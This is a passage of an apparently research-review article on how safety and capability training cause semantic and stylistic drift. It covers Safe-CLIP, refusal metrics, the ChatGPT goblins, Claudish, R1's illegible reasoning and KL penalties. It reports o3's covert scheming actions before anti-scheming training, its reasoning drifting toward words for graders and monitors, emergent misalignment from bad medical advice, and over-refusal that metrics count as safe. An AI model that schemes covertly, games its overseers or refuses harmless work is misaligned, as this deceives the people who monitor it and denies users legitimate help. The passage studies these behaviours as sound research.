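CLIP, a model that matches text with images, allows a more direct test. Its text encoder and image encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training places the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. CLIP never refuses or writes replies, so a refusal threshold or a reply template can't explain its mistakes.

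Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP to ignore sexual, violent and other unsafe content. They started from 165,000 ordinary photographs with captions, and used other models to generate an unsafe version of each caption and a picture to go with it. For the text encoder $T$, with $T_0$ as the frozen original, training aims for

$$T(\text{unsafe caption}) \approx T_0(\text{safe caption})$$

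and

$$T(\text{safe caption}) \approx T_0(\text{safe caption}).$$

The image encoder is trained with matching aims. The first is to cause semantic drift, so that a violent caption retrieves a peaceful picture. The second is to keep harmless captions where they were, using a preservation loss.

Safe-CLIP's fine-tuning did not seem to damage its ability to match safe photographs with their captions. The original CLIP ranked the correct caption first for 39.8% of safe photographs, and Safe-CLIP did so for 45.3%. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so practice on that kind of caption could have hidden a loss elsewhere.

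*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 11 image-classification datasets without training them on the categories. To classify a photograph of a dog, CLIP compares it with the name of each breed and chooses the closest match, so the test measures whether ordinary names still match the right pictures. The researchers also trained a control version on only the safe photographs and captions, with the preservation losses but no redirection.

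| Model | Classification accuracy (%) | Safe caption finds its photograph (%) | Unsafe caption finds the safe photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3 | 36.8 | 2.8 |
| Safe data only | 67.3 | 54.5 | 2.0 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 49.1 | 14.5 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 52.0 | 27.9 |

Safe-CLIP lost 22.1 points of accuracy but got better at finding photographs for safe captions. Training on safe data alone lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, which is ordinary forgetting. Accuracy fell by a further 15.1 points only when the researchers added unsafe data and redirection. Each version was trained only once, but the 15.1-point difference is large.

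Poor pairing of unsafe and safe captions seems to be part of the cause. One unsafe caption reads "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child", and its safe partner describes a cake on a table next to fruit. Redirection teaches the model that a sentence about a child matches a picture of a cake. Safe-CLIP also pushes each unsafe caption away from every safe picture in the training batch except its partner. If the batch includes a harmless photograph of a child at a table, training pushes the gun caption away from that too. SafeR-CLIP instead pairs each unsafe caption with the safe caption closest in meaning and doesn't push it away from the other safe pictures. These changes recovered 8 points of accuracy.

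The control doesn't prove that safety content was responsible. Keeping captions in place is easier than moving thousands of them, and a model trained to move sentences about dogs to pictures of furniture might lose just as much. Classification also uses both encoders, so some of the errors could come from the image encoder.

Image generators make it possible to isolate the effect of safety training on how text is interpreted. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. For the methods below, safety training changed only the text encoder, not the part that draws the picture. The researchers generated images for about 4,000 prompts and scored them with TIFA, a test in which another model answers questions about each image, such as whether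 the objects have the right colours. They compared TIFA with CLIPScore, a common measure of the overall match between a prompt and an image.

| Text encoder | CLIPScore | TIFA (%) | TIFA, food (%) | TIFA, counting (%) | Correct single object, separate test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 98.1 |
| DES | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 96.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.3 | 60.1 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 76.4 |
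| SafeR-CLIP | 22.4 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 55.9 | 76.6 |
| SAGE | 26.4 | 75.4 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 97.2 |

After Safe-CLIP training, Stable Diffusion failed to draw a single requested object about a quarter of the time. SafeR-CLIP was hardly better, despite its higher classification accuracy. DES, a method for suppressing sexual images, did much less damage overall but lost 13 points on food, which is unrelated to its purpose.

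The text encoder may have made these errors because it confused the prompts' meanings. Or it may have kept the meanings distinct but moved the prompts' embeddings to places that the unchanged image generator couldn't decode. In the second case, the encoder and generator would be mismatched, but neither would have lost information.

Yousaf and colleagues' measurements of the embeddings support the first reading, at least for DES. They found each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after safety training, then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets. If three of the five stayed the same, the overlap would be $3/7$, or about 0.43. Moving all the embeddings together would leave the overlap at 1. For DES, subjects whose neighbours changed more tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.90.

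They also measured how spread out the prompts were:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, $\bar z$ is the average embedding and $B$ is the number of prompts. After DES training, the spread was 80% of its original value overall and 68% for food. Prompts with different meanings had moved closer together. These are correlations over about a dozen subjects, but the researchers also intervened. Their own method, SAGE, adds terms to DES that preserve the spread and the neighbours, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

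This is the best evidence that safety training can cause semantic drift. Harmless sentences no longer retrieved what they literally describe, and a control for Safe-CLIP shows that ordinary forgetting explains only part of the damage. The drift is in how the model interprets text, as in Noukhovitch and colleagues' test of whether a translation agent still understood human English. But these encoders don't generate text, and redirection changes meanings on purpose, which refusal training does not. The result therefore shows that a narrow objective can cause drift, but it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is likely to be in a chat model.

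The training data also included some harmless sentences among the unsafe ones. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues built a larger dataset and labelled the generated captions and pictures separately. About 17% of the captions and 39% of the pictures were safe, but the earlier method would have redirected them all. A caption about fraud, for example, might produce a picture of an ordinary office. Their new method redirects only the captions and pictures labelled unsafe.

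Better labels don't remove the trade-off. As the researchers gave redirection more weight and preservation less, the share of harmful images fell from 3.3% to 0.7%, but the match between harmless prompts and their images also fell, from 0.258 to 0.241. The second drop may understate the damage, because the same kind of overall score barely reflected the damage from DES.

### Asking for a definition, a paraphrase and a translation

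A similar test for chat models would use the sentences they refuse to act on in a different task, such as translation. "Where can I buy a can of coke?" is a good test sentence because German uses *Cola* for the drink and *Koks* for the drug. A model that refuses to answer the question but translates "coke" as *Cola* has interpreted it correctly.

The test could work like this:

1. Before safety training, collect harmless sentences with dangerous-sounding words that the model interprets correctly.
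2. After training, find the ones it now refuses to act on.
3. Ask the model to define the word as the sentence uses it, rephrase the sentence without that word, and translate it.
4. Repeat the test with neutral words, and with a copy of the original model that has had an equal amount of repetitive training on a harmless subject.

| Explanation | Definition, paraphrase and translation | Neutral words and other tasks |
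|---|---|---|
| Changed word meaning | Wrong in a consistent way, such as *Koks* for the drink | Mostly normal |
| Lower threshold for refusing | Correct | Normal |
| General forgetting | More mistakes of many kinds | Also worse |
| Reply template | Correct once the model gets past the template | Normal, or oddly short and uniform |

The model might refuse these requests too. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 10 of XSTest's 25 requests for definitions. A refusal doesn't show that the model has the meaning wrong, so the tester needs another way to check. One way is to supply the German translation as far as "Wo kann ich eine Dose" and compare the probabilities the model gives to *Cola* and *Koks*. This would also bypass a template that affects only the opening words of a reply.

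Paraphrasing and translating a sentence test a model's grasp of context better than defining a word does, because a model could recite a dictionary definition of "kill" without understanding the sentence about Python. A model that passes all three tests still might not use the right meaning when it decides whether to refuse. It might translate "kill" correctly and yet refuse because of the word alone, which would be a fault in its decision rather than in its language.

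Pragmatic drift needs a separate test with people. A model that says "I can't" might lack the ability, be following a rule, or have failed to understand the question. The tester could ask people which of these they take a refusal to mean and check whether they are right. Llama 2's reply about the balloon would fail this test because it told the reader that a clear question made no sense.

### What refusal rates hide

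A refusal rate can miss semantic drift. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. A model that answered a question about killing a Python process with advice on snakes would count as fully compliant. This rule makes sense in a test of willingness to answer, but a model could improve its score while its understanding got worse.

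Safety classifiers have a different weakness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard labels the refusal of a harmless request "safe" because the refusal contains nothing harmful. If developers report only the share of safe replies, over-refusal counts as success. Searching for stock refusal phrases can also mislabel replies. In XSTest, this method counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry".

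A yes-or-no count also misses replies that are neither full answers nor refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point severity scale, where a hedged reply that omits important details gets a 2. This captures more of what the user loses. But a confident answer to the wrong question would still count as no refusal, so evaluators also need to check whether the model answered what the person asked.

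Averages can hide a loss even when the test measures the right thing. DES lost 13 points on food and about 1 on spatial relations, but under 5 overall. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in a study of safety erosion. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score over all the questions would not have shown the change.

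## Have deployed models drifted, and was safety training the cause?

Released chat models have picked up several odd language habits. Researchers have traced some of them to particular training rewards, mostly those for style, mathematics and code. The main exception is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose safety training may have made its reasoning more repetitive. None of these cases concerns safety erosion.

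### Goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, its staff noticed that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before, mostly in metaphors, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The use of these words increased further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI explained the cause in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. These figures imply that the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

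The prompt explained part of this difference. OpenAI also checked the reward it had used to train the personality by comparing scores for outputs on the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Outputs with either word scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of goblins increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs then became SFT examples, which reinforced the pattern. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its SFT data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

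OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

This is good evidence that a narrow reward can change a model's language on prompts that the reward never covered. The effects of refusal training could spread in the same way. But the model only used the word "goblin" more often, and the word kept its meaning even in metaphors. The reward also directly, if accidentally, favoured the word, whereas safety grading usually doesn't favour any particular wording in harmless replies.

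### Claudish

"Claudish" is a nickname for the dense English of Anthropic's Claude models and some other coding agents. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator from Claudish into plain English, gives "load-bearing" and "gated on" as typical expressions, both of which come from technical fields. Deng thinks the style is distinctive because Claude uses such terms so often, combines them in unusual ways and packs a lot into each sentence.

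Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, offered an explanation on 23 September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported it in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", 2026). He said that after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put more emphasis on mathematics and code and gave later models a lot of practice in writing technical explanations for other AI models.

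A language model has a much larger working memory than a person, so it can follow text that a person finds overloaded. Kernion traced overloaded writing to RL rewards, some of which favour text that models understand well, while others favour text that people understand well. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward explanations that are easy for people to read.

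The result was similar in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, where speakers trained with a machine listener often became harder for people to understand. Claudish only partly fits the definition of pragmatic drift, though, because a person may need longer to understand "owner-gated" but will usually get the intended meaning.

Kernion knows how Anthropic trained these models, which makes the explanation credible. But it doesn't come from an experiment, and mathematics, code and writing for other models all increased together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

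### What makes AI text hard to read?

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) looked for constructions that had slowed people down in earlier experiments.

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the book the professor wrote" |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." |
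| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Long distance between linked words | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" |

They also counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occurred in a large reference collection, and measured how predictable each text was overall.

The researchers collected text from 14 models. Nine were leading models or close to it, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. The models held casual conversations with a simulated user, fixed bugs in software projects and wrote school essays, although some of the small models did only some of these tasks.

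A technical subject might need rare words and long noun phrases, so Clark and colleagues also compared each sentence with a paraphrase, which they made by machine-translating the sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a construction was rarer in the paraphrases, the model had probably chosen it over a simpler way to say the same thing.

Most of the leading models used rare word pairs, nouns as verbs, and inanimate subjects more often than paraphrases of their text did. They also left out "that" more often. The translation program that produced the paraphrases may have exaggerated these differences, since such programs tend to replace unusual phrases with common ones. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the paraphrases differed much less from the originals for Llama and for two of the three Olmo models.

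All nine leading models also used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than people did. This comparison is limited because Clark and colleagues could make it only for the essays, and the human essays came from American pupils in grades 6 to 12. These essays had received high marks, but an adult journalist might also use rarer word combinations than a 14-year-old.

In the Olmo family, rare and unpredictable wording increased from the base model to the chat model, then again in the reasoning model, which resembled the leading models. Llama's chat model has had safety training, yet its text changed very little in translation. Safety training is therefore not enough to produce the dense style, although two small model families are too few to rule out that it contributes.

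Clark and colleagues did not test any readers, so their results don't show how much harder the text is to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) estimates that language models' rewrites of human texts take 1.57% longer to read per word than the originals, but because the rewrites are shorter, their estimated total reading time is 1.19% lower. These figures are also predictions, and a rewritten human text probably contains less jargon than a coding agent's report.

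### Pressure to be brief

Clark and colleagues suspected that models learn dense language when training rewards correct answers and discourages long ones. To test this, they trained a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. It could write each event in two correct ways, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". In most cases one of the two was shorter. The reward was

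$$R = c - \lambda n,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the charge per token. Some runs also had a KL penalty with strength $\beta$. If the shorter version saves $\Delta$ tokens, the best possible model under this objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{short})}{\pi_0(\text{long})}\, e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta},$$

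where $\pi_0$ is the reference model. With the strongest charge they tried, $\lambda = 0.1$, a saving of one token and $\beta = 0.04$, the last factor is about 12. A model that had used each version half the time would end up using the short one about 92% of the time. Without the KL penalty, only the length of training limits the shift.

The experiment roughly followed this prediction. With a length penalty and no KL penalty, the model left out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People vary more, and tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict. The model also began to drop "that" in similar phrases that were not in the training data, such as "sure (that)". Only one of four less similar constructions changed, and only without the KL penalty. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house".

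In the runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, both versions of a sentence earned exactly the same reward, yet the model's use of the short version ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Sullivan and Koller had proved that a reward for correctness permits drift, and in these runs some drift occurred in wording that didn't affect the reward. The drift probably occurred because training reinforces whatever wording appears in successful outputs, so a small chance preference can grow.

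A safety grader that ignores such choices might allow the same kind of random drift. The drift in this experiment did not change meaning, because both versions of each sentence mean the same thing.

### Does instruction tuning change style?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests. The study covered 24 features, including headings, lists, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature $f$, Mahapatra calculated

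$$AR(f) = \frac{\text{frequency in the model's text}}{\text{frequency in human text}},$$

so a value of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as people do. The table gives the average over the features.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
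| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not make the style worse, but the data don't support such a firm conclusion. The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and the test was too weak to show whether this was chance. A few extreme features can also dominate an average of ratios. OLMo's instruction-tuned version used headings about 2,097 times as often as the human text did, which accounts for about five-sixths of its average.

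The baseline is also a problem because Mahapatra compared the models' outputs with a broad collection of documents. Explanatory articles contain more headings than novels do, so some of the difference reflects the kind of text the models were writing, as Mahapatra acknowledges.

Only the two Llama pairs also involved RL from human feedback, and their averages moved in opposite directions. The comparison doesn't separate safety examples from the rest of instruction tuning, so it can't show whether safety training changed the models' style. Counting headings also would not detect a change in meaning.

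Mahapatra also trained four small models from scratch, three of them with a reward for less predictable word choices, and recommends the strongest version. Its perplexity was 786.5, compared with 48.4 for the ordinary model. Its text may have been more varied, but it was much worse at predicting language.

### Later releases

Some of these habits have since weakened. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult language, and eight of the differences clearly exceeded the measurement uncertainty. Kernion also thought Opus 5.5 struck a better balance, but did not claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6.

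The marketing agency Graphite reached a similar result by comparing articles by people and models on 9,974 topics. Franzen (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the gap between the words people used and the words Claude used was 19% smaller for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5. Even so, Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did.

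In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that Fable 5.2's answers to 900 test questions were 43% shorter than Fable 5.1's, and that em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one in every 20 answers. The evaluators still estimated that Fable 5.2 would win only 25% of comparisons for natural expression. Anthropic has not explained which change in training removed the dashes.

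These improvements show that a more capable model doesn't have to write densely. They also make it unlikely that safety training was the main cause, unless Anthropic greatly reduced or changed it at the same time. But removing a noticeable habit doesn't necessarily make the rest of the text easier to read.

### Mixed languages and illegible reasoning

Drift has also appeared in the reasoning that models write before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, began to mix languages in its reasoning when DeepSeek trained it by RL from a base model, mainly with rewards for correct answers. This drift came from capability training, since R1-Zero had no safety training.

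For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added SFT on readable reasoning and a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. It tested the reward separately on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning gradually mixed languages more when the reward was absent. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, with about the same accuracy in mathematics and slightly worse performance in coding.

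A model can mix languages without losing meaning. DeepSeek's later V3.2 model sometimes writes the Chinese for "at least" in an English sentence where the phrase makes sense. Odd wording also isn't always an efficient private code. In puzzles about animals, V3.2 may shorten "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. The model seems to be imitating the way people write quick notes.

Arun Jose reported in 2025 that R1 and other reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages. Jose asked R1 each of 100 difficult science questions three times and had GPT-4o score the reasoning for illegibility. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with R1 running on a different company's servers.

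| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more (%) | Correct answers (%) | Incorrect answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.30 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.28 | 0 | 40.5 | 28.8 |

The worst passages disappeared and the answers improved. On the questions where Jose had found the least legible reasoning, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Most of R1's apparent drift therefore most likely came from a fault in how Targon ran the model, not from its training.

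Jose found the repeat convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. But Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning could still help a model, even if clear reasoning would help it more. The repeat didn't test that possibility, and it covered only R1.

### OpenAI's o3

The closest case to narrow safety fine-tuning is a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers further trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason before acting about a set of rules against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that, across a range of tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

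Those figures measure behaviour before and after training. The Decoder reported that the study also found non-standard terms in the models' reasoning, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", which kept appearing where they made little sense. The researchers found them by comparing how often each word occurred in the reasoning and in ordinary web text.

This comparison shows that o3's vocabulary was far from normal English, but not which stage of training was responsible. Finding that out would require the same counts for the model before and after anti-scheming training, and a separate comparison for o3's original safety training, which it had already been through when the study began.

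In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of o3 from a period of RL on capabilities, before any safety training. They found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in the model's reasoning during this period. The words also came to refer more often to whoever might be grading or monitoring the model, instead of to something in the task.

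The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI". METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly named Redwood as the organisation testing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that "Redwood" seems to have become a name for almost anything related to AI safety or testing, so this may not have been a simple mistake.

This is the clearest evidence of semantic drift in a widely used model, and capability training caused the drift. The changes were modest, since a reader who knows that "watchers" means the graders can follow the sentence. But the researchers needed extensive manual review to find them. In a discussion of *Metagaming matters*, one co-author wrote that even the model's full reasoning often fitted many contradictory explanations of its actions.

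Some of the stranger words also seem to have appeared before safety training. A sample from that discussion, apparently from the same early version of o3, contains the phrase "overshadow parted illusions".

Safety training may have made the repetition worse. One of the researchers on the anti-scheming study later read reasoning that o3 produced before its original safety training and found much less of the extreme repetition seen in the released model, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". The researcher had expected capability training to account for all of it, but now attributes most of it to the supervised fine-tuning in safety training, which included examples of reasoning.

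If so, safety training caused structural drift, which would be an exception to the expectation that SFT protects the language it covers. The training examples could be the reason. OpenAI has used reasoning written by its own models in this kind of safety training, so SFT could have copied and strengthened odd phrases already in that reasoning, much as it did with the goblins. Nobody has tested this explanation. The comparison was also informal and included no word counts, so it is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiments on image models.

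Not all newer models are more consistent. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the reasoning had started to loop. We can't tell from these results which part of training caused the increase.

On present evidence, safety training accounts for little of the drift documented in released models. It probably increased o3's repetition, but capability training had already changed what some of o3's words referred to. Companies rarely publish outputs from before and after safety training, so smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI could check for them by giving the same harmless prompts to o3 from before and after safety training and counting the repetitions and unusual words.

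## How do KL penalties, replay and preservation losses work?

KL penalties, replay and preservation losses can limit drift without anyone knowing in advance which words will change, whereas OpenAI could filter out mentions of goblins only after its staff had noticed them. These methods keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, or to earlier data, while it learns something new. Depending on the method, they compare output probabilities, example texts, internal features or weights, so they miss different kinds of drift.

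### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

In RL, a developer can subtract a charge from the reward for each output. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, write the adjusted reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the original reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. A reply costs more the more its probability has grown. Averaged over the model's own replies, the charge equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence with the trained model first.

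Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request in only three ways. It can comply, refuse clearly, or refuse in garbled English. A safety grader checks only whether the model refused.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Best probability at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.900 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Clear refusal | 0.099 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Garbled refusal | 0.001 | 1 | 0.010 |

If the model gives each refusal half the time partway through training, the garbled refusal is 500 times as common as in the reference model, so its penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 500 \approx 0.62$ and its adjusted reward is 0.38. The clear refusal is only about five times as common as in the reference model, so its adjusted reward is 0.84. RL therefore shifts probability from the garbled refusal to the clear one, even though the grader scores them equally.

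This shifting stops when every reply has the same adjusted reward. Setting $R$ to a constant and rearranging gives the best possible model,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. It is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out.

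At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 1 multiplies a reply's original probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Both refusals get this factor, while compliance gets a factor of 1. Dividing by $Z$ then leaves compliance with almost no probability, and the clear refusal is still 99 times as likely as the garbled one.

With no penalty, every split between the two refusals is equally good. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this holds for any reward of 0 or 1, since a model that always writes one acceptable output scores the same as one that writes a variety of them. Clark and colleagues' experiment with optional "that" had this kind of tie, and the outcome depended on the random seed. Dymetman also notes that some researchers working on reasoning models have recently recommended dropping the penalty.

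Keeping the original proportions is a drawback for a developer who wants varied answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, raise the rewards of good but rare outputs until all good outputs are equally likely. In the refusal example, the grader counts the garbled refusal as good, so this method would make the garbled refusal as common as the clear one.

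### When the penalty stops protecting language

The penalty has to be weak enough for the model to learn to refuse. At $\beta = 1$, the best model would still comply 77% of the time. But a weak penalty also leaves the model's language exposed to small errors in the reward. For any two replies $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}.$$

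Suppose the grader scores the garbled refusal slightly higher, at 1.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the clear refusal is still favored by about 36 to 1. At $\beta = 0.01$, the garbled refusal is favored by about 222 to 1. The two are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.022. A KL penalty can therefore preserve language where the grader scores both kinds of wording equally, but a developer can't rely on it where the grader rewards something odd, as OpenAI's reward did with goblins.

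Updating the reference model also weakens the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a developer who trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model, and repeats. After $k$ rounds, the optimum is the same as with the original reference model and a penalty of $\beta/k$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would change the odds from 36 to 1 in favor of the clear refusal to 222 to 1 against it. In practice, resetting the reference model led to a higher true reward than lowering $\beta$ did, so the formula doesn't fully describe the effect of resetting.

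Elastic Reset, a method from Noukhovitch and colleagues, keeps a moving average of the model's weights during RL. At regular intervals, it replaces the model with this average and restarts the average from the original weights. The model can change freely between resets, and each reset moves it part of the way back to the original.

The formula for $\pi^*$ also assumes that the network can represent the best distribution exactly. Dymetman gives an example in which it can't, using a reference model with five possible outputs, three of them acceptable. One candidate gives acceptable outputs 93% of the time and keeps them in their original proportions. Another gives acceptable outputs 98% of the time but produces one of them 88% of the time. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the repetitive candidate scores higher. A safety-trained model could narrow to one stock refusal in the same way, even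 with a KL penalty.

### Two versions of the penalty

A model can write too many different replies for anyone to calculate the full KL divergence, so training estimates it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that common ways of estimating it have quite different effects. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, so their results concern capability training.

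Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in the formula above, pushes the model in the right direction on average. Putting the same log ratio directly into the training loss has no effect on average. It lowers the probability of whichever reply the model wrote, and over many samples these changes cancel out because probabilities must add up to 1, leaving only noise. Some runs that used this loss became unstable.

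GRPO puts a different expression into the loss. For each token it uses

$$\rho - 1 - \ln \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_0(\text{token})}{\pi(\text{token})}.$$

The average value of this expression is the KL divergence with the trained model first. But its average gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights, is that of the divergence with the reference model first. This follows from averaging Shah and colleagues' gradient over the possible next tokens.

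The order matters because putting the reference model first imposes a very large penalty for dropping a reply altogether. In the original three-reply example, with both refusals scored 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best model under that penalty would comply about 9% of the time instead of 0.04%. It would still give the clear refusal 99 times for every garbled one. Two studies that both report "a KL penalty of 0.1" may therefore have constrained their models differently, and one may not have constrained its model at all.

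### The KL term in supervised fine-tuning

SFT has no reward to subtract a penalty from, so the developer adds a KL term to the loss. At each position in a text, the developer can compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested a KL penalty against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They calculated the penalty on the same examples the model was learning. It was effective against emergent misalignment, but the model also struggled to learn an artificial arithmetic task that required answers very different from its usual ones.

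Refusal training would have the same conflict. If the KL term covers only harmful requests, it resists the change the developer wants and does not measure any change in harmless conversations. A better choice is to train on one set of prompts and calculate the divergence on another:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{refusals}}\left[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmless}}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

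The weight $\lambda$ now controls how much the model's harmless replies may change, without directly opposing the refusals.

A safety-erosion experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. The researchers trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones, according to their earlier report, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

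The researchers next rewrote the medical examples as questions and answers about other subjects, such as finance, and calculated a KL term on them. The new model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the KL term and continued training, the bad behaviour spread again.

With a weaker KL term, the general answers could look normal even though the underlying change had occurred. Misaligned answers appeared when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. Similarly, a language test after safety training might be misleading, because a model could pass it and still drift when later training pushes it a little further.

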